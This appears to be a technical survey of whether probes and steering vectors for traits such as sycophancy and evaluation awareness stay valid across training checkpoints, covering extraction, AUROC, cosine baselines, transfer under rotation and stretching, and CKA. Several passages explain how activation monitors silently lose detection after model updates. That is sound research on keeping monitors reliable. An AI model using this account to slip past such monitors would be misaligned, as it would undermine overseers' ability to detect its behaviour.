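# Comparability of Probes and Steering Directions Across Model Checkpoints

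## Trait directions, checkpoints and the question of sameness

A trait direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that researchers use to measure or change a trait of the model's behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or willingness to refuse harmful requests. Researchers compute the vector from examples with and without the trait. They can then score new text by how far its activations lie along the vector, or add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait and subtract it to weaken the trait. Each vector comes from one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, and developers usually continue training the model afterwards.

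Suppose a developer extracts a sycophancy direction from a chat model, trains the model further, and uses the direction to score both checkpoints on the same test conversations. If the new checkpoint's average score is lower, it may flatter less, or it may flatter as much as before but encode flattery differently, so that the old direction misses part of it. Extracting a new direction from the new checkpoint does not settle the question, because the two scores would then come from different directions as well as different models.

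Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated the two with a crossed design. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to speak as one of 30 characters, Charles Darwin among them, and asked whether this had also changed which statements the model represents as true. Their instrument was a linear probe, a classifier that gives each activation a score, here for truth. They fitted one probe on the original model and another on each fine-tuned model, then scored 14,400 statements with every pairing of model and probe. The mean scores were:

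| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Scoring each model with its own probe gives a fall of 0.715. On average, changing the model accounts for 0.320 of that and changing the probe for 0.395. The old and new probes pointed in almost the same direction, and their scores for the statements on the Darwin model had a rank correlation of 0.99, so the new probe mostly changed the level of the scores rather than their order.

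### Layers, the residual stream and training stages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers: 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer holds an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the two additions as

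$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_\ell)),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ and LN is a step that normalises its size. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Later layers take their input from the same sum, which is why a vector that a researcher adds at layer 16 can affect the words the model produces at the end.

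Training changes the weights, which changes what each block adds. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through the usual training stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

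Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that pass a check. The institute released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, so outsiders can follow one direction through the whole sequence. Most developers of open models publish only the final version.

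### Extracting a direction

The most common way to find a trait direction is to take the difference between two averages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. It adapted a procedure that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed for chat models in 2025. Vectors made this way are called persona vectors.

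The researchers first write contrasting prompts. A chat model can be told to be sycophantic, but a base model has not learned to follow instructions, so they describe a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. In one description, Alex has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him"; in the opposite one, he prides himself on intellectual honesty. Each description is followed by an unfinished situation, such as one in which Alex is asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. Each trait has five pairs of descriptions and twenty situations.

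A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each continuation from 0 to 100, once for whether it shows the intended character and once for coherence. The researchers keep only continuations that score above 50 on both. Without this filter, an early checkpoint that often ignores the description would fill both sets with similar text and leave little difference to measure. With the filter, the method produces no vector for a checkpoint that cannot yet write coherently. Human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, although these were easy pairs, in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70.

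For every continuation that survives, the researchers record the residual stream at one fixed layer (16 or 20, depending on the trait) and average it over the generated tokens. They average again over all continuations that show the trait, do the same for those that show its opposite, and subtract:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Features the two sets share, such as grammar, topic and the name Alex, largely cancel, leaving the differences between them, including variations in wording unrelated to the trait.

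### Scoring, probing and steering

The simplest way to read a trait from a new activation $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$. A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. The usual kind is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

and chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \beta\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

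The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which matters because an activation often has more dimensions than the researcher has examples. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements. Since refitting changes the offset and the scale along with the direction, they also rescaled scores before comparing models, so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1 under each probe:

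$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}.$$

AUROC is the standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so a perfect probe reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if further training lowered every score by the same amount, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would start to miss cases.

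For comparing two directions, researchers use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In high dimensions almost all pairs of random vectors are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions the cosine of a random pair typically lies within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the angle is more than 70 degrees.

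Steering adds the vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of activations at that layer in the model they are steering. The coefficient $c$ is therefore a fraction of the typical activation: 0.5 for sycophancy in the base model. Without $\mu$, a push of fixed size would be large in one checkpoint and slight in another.

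### Four meanings of "the same direction"

The claim that a direction is the same at a later checkpoint can mean any of four things, and each requires a different kind of study.

| Kind of sameness | What it claims | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The vectors from both checkpoints point the same way | Repeat the extraction at each checkpoint and compute cosines |
| Detection | The old probe still separates the classes | Freeze the probe and measure its AUROC on new activations |
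| Causal | The old vector still produces the trait | Steer the later checkpoint with it and score the output |
| Naming | The trait it tracks is still the one on its label | Compare it with neighbouring traits and with independent measures of the trait |

Geometric comparisons depend heavily on the prompts used to build the directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) built mean-difference directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it, in ten open models. The prompts combined each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and the task text stayed identical. Directions built with the same wording on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, changing only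 the "ordinary use" wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. A correlation across four models is coarse, but the slopes largely replicated on separate halves of the test items.

Noël compared different models rather than successive checkpoints of one model, but the same problem applies to checkpoints. If a developer rewrites the prompts between extractions, the direction can appear to rotate a lot even though the model has not changed. Fixing the prompts does not fully remove the problem for the persona method, because each checkpoint generates its own continuations, so the averages come from different text.

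Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, avoided re-extraction by reusing old probes on updated models. Duan first fitted logistic probes on two chat models for four properties of a prompt, such as whether it is harmful or contains personal information. Duan then updated the models, ran the same held-out prompts through them, and subtracted each probe's old AUROC from its new one. The labels describe the prompts, so they stay valid even if the updated model would reply differently. AUROC often fell after fine-tuning but seldom after weight compression. A drop alone cannot show whether the information is gone or has only moved; the researcher must fit a new probe to find out.

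Nor does successful detection establish that the model uses the direction. Probes often pick up features with no causal role in the output, as *Line of Sight* (2025) notes in explaining why its own analysis goes on to steering. Even for a trait the model does use, the best direction for reading it can differ from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous family of directions,

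$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ describes how much activations vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that discounts noisy dimensions, and a large one gives the plain mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best nearer the mean difference than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They held the side effect on unrelated text constant, so no direction could win by disturbing the model more.

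Suppose a trait shifts activations equally along two axes, so that the mean difference is (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The best linear probe divides each component of the mean difference by the variance on that axis, so it points along (1/9, 1), about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. If later training made the two variances equal without moving the class means, a refitted probe would point along (1, 1), while the mean-difference direction would not change. Two developers tracking the same model, one with each method, would then disagree about whether the direction had moved.

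For causal sameness, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extract a vector at a source checkpoint $M_r$, steer a target checkpoint $M$ with it, and report

$$\Delta_\tau(M, M_r) = \tau_{\text{steered}}(M, v^{M_r}) - \tau_{\text{base}}(M),$$

the change in the judge's score for trait $\tau$. They repeat some of the tests with random vectors of equal length, and with vectors from the same continuations after randomly flipping the trait labels, to rule out the possibility that any push would do. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model.

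Such a result does not imply that the vectors point the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores change by roughly $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each dimension of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, even if they point in very different directions. The argument covers only small pushes on a given prompt, because the approximation fails for strong pushes and $J$ varies from prompt to prompt. Their experiments are weaker evidence. In one, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced similar sentiment scores, but this could equally mean that neither steered much. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better evidence. They extracted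 the evil vector separately from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, and all of them steered the model.

Conversely, a steering vector can stay almost intact while its effect largely disappears. Developers can write a steering vector permanently into a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of that edit, yet the behaviour the edit had suppressed or induced sometimes largely reverted. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed this, and the paper recommends testing behaviour again after every fine-tune.

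A direction's name is the hardest thing to check, because a vector can pass all the other tests under the wrong label. Vennemeyer and colleagues split sycophancy into agreement with a user's false claim, when the model knows the right answer, and praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to the agreement direction at every layer. Steering along the agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other behaviours by about one point at most. Most of this evidence comes from simple arithmetic and factual questions, and the effects were weaker on harder material. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire people use to rate chatbots, also found three separate factors within the trait, which it names uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

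Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has a name for the property at stake. A test has measurement invariance, as *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains, when its items measure the same thing in different groups. In the usual notation,

$$P(X \mid \xi, g) = P(X \mid \xi),$$

so that the score $X$ depends on the underlying trait $\xi$ and not on the group $g$. Here the groups are checkpoints. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the same standards to AI models and warns that a sycophancy test should not merely measure politeness. The developer with the lower score faces exactly this risk. A vector extracted from a mixture of flattering and over-agreeable replies responds to both, so its score can fall because the new model has stopped praising its users, even if it endorses their mistakes as often as before.

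## How a direction changes when the representation shifts, rotates or stretches

A direction is a list of several thousand numbers that have meaning only in combination with the weights that write to and read from the residual stream. When further training changes those weights, the representation of a trait can shift, rotate, stretch or fade. These changes affect an old probe's scores in different ways, and they affect steering vectors differently from probes.

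### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose someone applies the same rotation to every vector in a model's residual stream and adjusts the weights to compensate. The model still computes exactly what it computed before. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers and used it to compress them. In simplified form, a block does the following to the stream:

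$$h_{\text{next}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the stream, $\sigma$ stands for the block's nonlinear step, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back. The division by length is RMSNorm, the normalisation step in many current models. Now take a rotation matrix $Q$, for which $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace $h$ by $Qh$, $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. A rotation does not change lengths, so the nonlinear step receives

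$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top\,\frac{Qh}{\lVert Qh\rVert} = W_{\text{in}}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

the same input as before. The block's output comes out rotated by $Q$, like the stream it joins, so the same argument covers the next block. At the end, the matrix that turns the stream into word probabilities undoes the rotation.

The compensation is exact only if the same rotation is applied to the token embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Some models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one axis of the space differently from the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the compensation works for these models too. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotated copies to run language models on 4-bit numbers. If the rotation is random, a sycophancy vector from the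 original model will be nearly perpendicular to the one from the copy, although the two models compute the same function.

Independently trained models differ by a rotation of this kind, among other things, because each starts from its own random weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch. Along the straight line between their weights, the loss (the prediction error) rose by as much as 4.35 above that of the two models. The researchers then matched up the neurons and attention heads and rotated one residual stream to fit the other, which cut this barrier to 0.41. When they only allowed the stream's coordinates to be reordered, the barrier was 1.58. The angles of the rotation they first fitted covered the circle almost evenly, as one would expect if each model had settled into an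 arbitrary orientation.

Successive checkpoints of one run are more likely to share coordinates, because the later one starts from the earlier one's weights. Rotating the whole stream also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has zero slope in that direction and the gradient does not push the weights that way. Some rotation is still possible because common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately. This can add a little rotation to an update, and small amounts could accumulate over trillions of tokens. The evidence so far suggests that they usually do not add up to an arbitrary rotation. Sturgeon and colleagues' probes hardly turned during fine-tuning, and persona vectors from early pretraining still steered the finished chat model. Both results would be unlikely if training had rotated the coordinates arbitrarily.

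When two checkpoints share coordinates, it is meaningful to apply a direction from the older one to the newer one, but the trait's representation may still have moved within those coordinates.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a model whose activations have only two dimensions. Texts with the trait cluster around (2, 0) and texts without it around (−2, 0), each with a normal spread of 1 in every direction. The probe is (1, 0) with its threshold at 0, so it labels a text positive when the first coordinate is above zero. For normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC depends only on the separation $d'$, the distance between the two class means along the probe divided by the spread:

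$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $d' = 4$ and the AUROC is about 0.998. Recall, the share of positive texts that the probe catches, is 98%. The table shows what further training could do:

| Change | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Frozen recall at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 98% |
| Both classes shift by −3 along the first axis | 0.998 | 0.998 | 16% |
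| The space rotates by 60 degrees | 0.92 | 0.998 | 84% |
| The space rotates by 90 degrees | 0.5 | 0.998 | 50% |
| The class means shrink to (±0.5, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 69% |

The shift moves the positive class to −1 and the negative class to −5. The scores stay in the same order, but a monitor that keeps its threshold at 0 now misses five out of six positive texts. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original performance without changing the direction.

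A rotation preserves all the information in the representation, but the old probe is no longer aligned with it. The separation along the old probe falls with the cosine of the angle, from 4 to $4\cos\theta$. AUROC changes slowly near its ceiling, so a rotation of 30 degrees lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.993. At 60 degrees the separation has halved, but AUROC is still about 85% as far above chance as before the rotation. Sadeghi and Becker encountered this compression when comparing probes between models and recomputed their results in $d'$, which is sensible for checkpoints too. Past 90 degrees the AUROC drops below 0.5, and at 180 degrees the old probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

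When the class means move closer together relative to the spread within each class, the classes overlap more, and refitting the probe does not help. If the distance between the means and the spread change by the same factor, AUROC does not change. An AUROC of 0.76 from a frozen probe therefore has at least two explanations, a rotation of about 76 degrees or a loss of separation. Refitting distinguishes them because it raises AUROC only after a rotation.

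Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, draw much the same distinction to explain why neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. They treat an activation as a sum of feature vectors, one for each pattern the network has learned. If a feature vector rotates and later layers go on reading the old direction, realigning the reader can repair the damage. Later layers cannot recover lost capacity, although further training could restore some of it by lengthening the feature vector. The researchers define the capacity of feature $i$ as

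$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ is its vector and the sum runs over all features in the layer, $i$ included. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length at 60 degrees to each other have 0.8 each, and if one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5.

The toy example rotates the whole space at once, which is the most harmless kind of rotation. Real training might rotate a sycophancy feature towards a politeness feature while leaving politeness unchanged, and a refitted probe would then recover only part of the lost performance. In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, a feature that the new training data never activate does not change, except that weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, gradually shrinks it. The features that change most are those the new data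 activate but that now count towards the opposite answer. If language models behave similarly, fine-tuning on mathematics should disturb a sycophancy direction less than preference training on flattering replies does. This is a guess, because the researchers' practical case was a vision model.

### How steering vectors and probes move

Suppose the new checkpoint's activations are an exact function of the old ones, $h' = Ah + t$, where the matrix $A$ rotates or stretches the space and $t$ shifts it. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, which takes $h$ to $h + \delta$. In the new coordinates the same displacement is

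$$\big(A(h+\delta)+t\big) - \big(Ah+t\big) = A\delta .$$

The shift cancels, and the steering vector moves by the forward map $A$.

A probe is a scoring function, so its new version should give every text the score that the old one gave. Substituting $h = A^{-1}(h'-t)$ into the old score yields

$$w\cdot h + b = (A^{-\top}w)\cdot h' + \big(b - (A^{-\top}w)\cdot t\big).$$

The probe is therefore transformed by the transpose of the reverse map, $w' = A^{-\top}w$, and its offset changes to account for the shift. The relation between real models is only approximate, so researchers fit one map in each direction by regression. They use the forward map for steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map for probes.

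A stretch changes steering vectors and probes differently. Let $A = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because a push must double along the first axis to have the same effect as before. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because the first coordinate is now twice as large and needs half the weight. The cosine between the two results is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The old probe scored the activation (1, −1) at 0. The stretch moves this activation to (2, −1), which the new probe still scores at 0, but using (2, 1) as the probe would wrongly give 3.

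For a rotation, $A^{-\top} = A$ and the two laws agree. When the whole space grows by the same factor in every direction, they agree on direction but not length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The cosine between them depends on the choice of coordinates. In the stretch above, a probe and a steering vector that initially coincided ended up 37 degrees apart, although what each does stayed the same. Their dot product, the amount by which one unit of steering raises the probe's score, stayed at 2.

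The same two laws apply to other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split an activation into features from a learned dictionary. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole autoencoders between models, using the reverse map for the detecting directions and the forward map for the writing directions. Using the wrong law can ruin a probe. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Google's Gemma model with the steering law, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC, compared with 86–91% with the probe law.

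Which coordinate changes leave the model's output the same also depends on where in the model the researcher reads the coordinates. In the residual stream, RMSNorm allows free rotation but not free stretching, so a stretch there is a real change. Inside an attention head, the model compares query and key vectors by their dot product. Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match leaves the output unchanged, as Yao and colleagues note, so the cosine between two key vectors can change even when the model's computation does not. Trait directions usually come from the residual stream, where this problem does not arise.

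### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

The mean difference $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ depends only on the two class means. The best linear probe also takes account of the noise around them. Along a direction $w$, the squared separation is

$$d'^2(w) = \frac{(w\cdot\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class: how much each dimension varies among texts with the same label, and which dimensions vary together. The direction that maximises this ratio is the Fisher discriminant,

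$$w_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

If both classes are normal with the same covariance, no other score of any kind achieves a higher AUROC. The family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared runs between the two formulas, and another way to write it shows what it does:

$$w_\gamma \propto \big[(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_W + \gamma\,\tau I\big]^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\tau$ is the average variance per dimension. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula treats the noise as equal in all directions and returns the mean difference. At $\gamma = 0$ it trusts the measured covariance completely and returns the Fisher discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions, which is the usual case, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse and that end of the family is unusable as it stands. The best probes lay near $\gamma = 0.5$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain mean difference reached only 0.60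 to 0.89.

A change in the noise alone can move the Fisher discriminant, even if the noise only becomes correlated and the variance on each axis stays the same. In the earlier weak case, with class means at (±0.5, 0) and unit spread, the best probe is (1, 0) and its AUROC is 0.76. If further training gives the noise in the two coordinates a correlation of 0.8 but leaves the means and the variance on each axis unchanged, the best probe becomes (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away, and its AUROC is 0.88. The second coordinate is still unrelated to the trait, but it now predicts the noise in the first, so subtracting some of it gives a cleaner score. The frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.76.

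The reverse change is more troublesome. If a developer fitted (1, −0.8) while the correlation existed and then froze it, its AUROC would fall from 0.88 to 0.71 once the correlation disappeared. Refitting would raise it only to 0.76, which a mean-difference probe would have scored throughout. Better probes can be more fragile because they exploit regularities in the noise that later training may not preserve.

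The two formulas also fit the transfer laws. Under $h' = Ah + t$ the mean difference becomes $A\Delta\mu$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma_W A^\top$, so the Fisher discriminant becomes

$$(A\Sigma_W A^\top)^{-1}A\Delta\mu = A^{-\top}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

The mean difference transforms exactly as a steering vector does, and the Fisher discriminant exactly as a probe does, so neither requires fitting a map. Directions between these two, and logistic probes with a penalty on large weights, follow neither law exactly, because both treat all axes of the space alike and a stretch changes which axes are long. Refitting such a logistic probe after a pure stretch will generally give a somewhat different direction from moving the old one by the probe law.

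### Reading a cosine in thousands of dimensions

We can derive the typical cosine of 0.016 between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions by rotating the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other, taken as a vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates sum to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/4,096 and the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Most random pairs therefore lie within one degree of a right angle. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result to the mathematician Émile Borel.

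A cosine of 0.3 is 19 of these standard deviations above zero, so chance in this sense cannot explain it. But it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so most of each vector is perpendicular to the other. If the noise were equal in all directions and a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.998, a frozen probe at this cosine would have an AUROC of about 0.80. A steering vector at this cosine would push the model 3.2 units perpendicular to the new direction for every unit along it.

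Random directions are a weak standard of comparison, however, because real activations do not fill the space evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what a layer adds to Llama's 4,096-dimensional stream clusters in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. Cosines between the additions of neighbouring layers on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the textbook value. For steering vectors the gap can be far larger. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, took a vector against sycophancy from Qwen3-14B and measured its cosine with 320 random directions of each of three kinds:

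| How the random directions were made | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| From the original text pairs, with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 25.3% |

A cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable by the second standard. The third standard is stricter still, because the individual pairs in this dataset differ largely along one axis. Swapping labels at random reverses some of the differences, but their average still tends to lie along that axis, in one direction or the other. Luo and colleagues show that adding more pairs does not prevent this. The cosine was still informative, because label-swapped vectors closer to the original also had more of its effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

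Sampling noise also limits how high the cosine between two checkpoints can be. Suppose the class means are 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. A mean difference computed from 1,000 texts per class then contains noise with a squared length of about 8.2, against 16 for the true difference. Two such estimates from separate texts would have a cosine of about 16/(16 + 8.2), or 0.66, even at the same checkpoint. With 100 texts per class, it would be 0.16. Real noise is often much smaller, and Noël's same-wording directions agreed at 0.9995, but a developer can measure it only by splitting the examples in half and extracting a direction from each half. A cosine of 0.6 between checkpoints means a large rotation if the two halves agree at 0.99, but very little if they agree at 0.66.

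## Comparing whole representations with CKA, Procrustes and model stitching

A cosine compares one direction at a time and presupposes that both checkpoints use the same coordinates. Other methods compare everything that two models compute at some layer. The researcher runs the same $n$ texts through both models, records one activation per text, and subtracts each model's average. This gives two matrices, $X$ for the older model and $Y$ for the newer one, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension. The methods in common use differ mainly in the changes they ignore:

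| Method | Question it answers | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Are the same texts similar to each other in both models? | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform growth |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | How closely do the activations match after the best rotation? | Shifts, rotations, reflections |
| Affine map | How much of one model's activations can a linear function predict from the other's? | Shifts, and any reversible linear change in the activations it predicts from |
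| Stitching | Can one model's upper layers work with the other's lower layers? | Whatever the connecting map can undo, and whatever the upper layers do not use |

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. For each model, the researcher computes the dot product between the activations of every pair of texts, which gives the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It simplifies to

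$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if the models differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of size, and 0 if no dimension of one correlates with any dimension of the other.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks from different random weights and tried to match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression was right 45.4% of the time, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure unaffected by any reversible linear change to the representations, at best 10.6%. In transformers the older measures also did reasonably well, so CKA's advantage there was small.

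Rotations leave dot products unchanged, so CKA cannot detect them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, rotating the space by 90 degrees reduced the frozen probe's accuracy to chance, yet the CKA between the two checkpoints would be 1.

A high CKA does not protect a trait direction from outright loss either. Another way to write the formula shows why:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}} .$$

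Here $\lambda^X_i$ is the variance of the old activations along their $i$-th principal axis, $\lambda^Y_j$ is the same for the new ones, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the texts' positions on the two axes. Suppose the old model has a topic axis with variance 100 and a sycophancy axis with variance 1. Further training keeps the topic axis and replaces the sycophancy axis with unrelated noise of the same variance. Then

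$$\text{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.9999 .$$

No probe could recover sycophancy from the new activations, but CKA has fallen by only 0.0001, because an axis with a hundredth of the variance gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. The example is artificial, but Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real image classifiers, which shared mainly their axes of greatest variance. In the last hidden layer, they shared about ten of the 64 dimensions, which matches the number of image classes.

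Choosing a different summary would not help much, because any average over the whole space can miss the loss of a single direction. In this example, a regression would still explain 100/101, or 99%, of the variance. CCA, which weights all axes equally, would fall to 0.5, but only because there are two axes. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, losing one axis would leave it at 0.9998.

A low CKA can also be misleading. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can lack a high CKA even if they differ only in how their features are scaled. If 4,096 axes have equal variance and training stretches one enough to dominate the rest, the CKA between the representations before and after training approaches 1/64 (about 0.016), even though a linear map could undo the stretch exactly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows analytically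 that strong, irrelevant noise in many dimensions can also lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations, to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the signal occupies and $P$ is the number of examples. With 10 signal dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that Davari and colleagues changed CKA values without changing what the network does.

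The number of texts matters as well. For two matrices of independent random noise with $p$ columns each, the formula gives about

$$\frac{p}{n+p+1}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts this is 0.80, for two "models" that have nothing in common. Real activations vary mostly along fewer axes, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* recommends a debiased estimate. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that such an estimate is near zero at chance and can be slightly negative. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so even the debiased estimate is not exactly right on average. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimate can be arbitrarily small for perfectly aligned representations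 when researchers sample few inputs and few neurons. This is more of a problem for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can record every dimension.

### Rotations and affine maps

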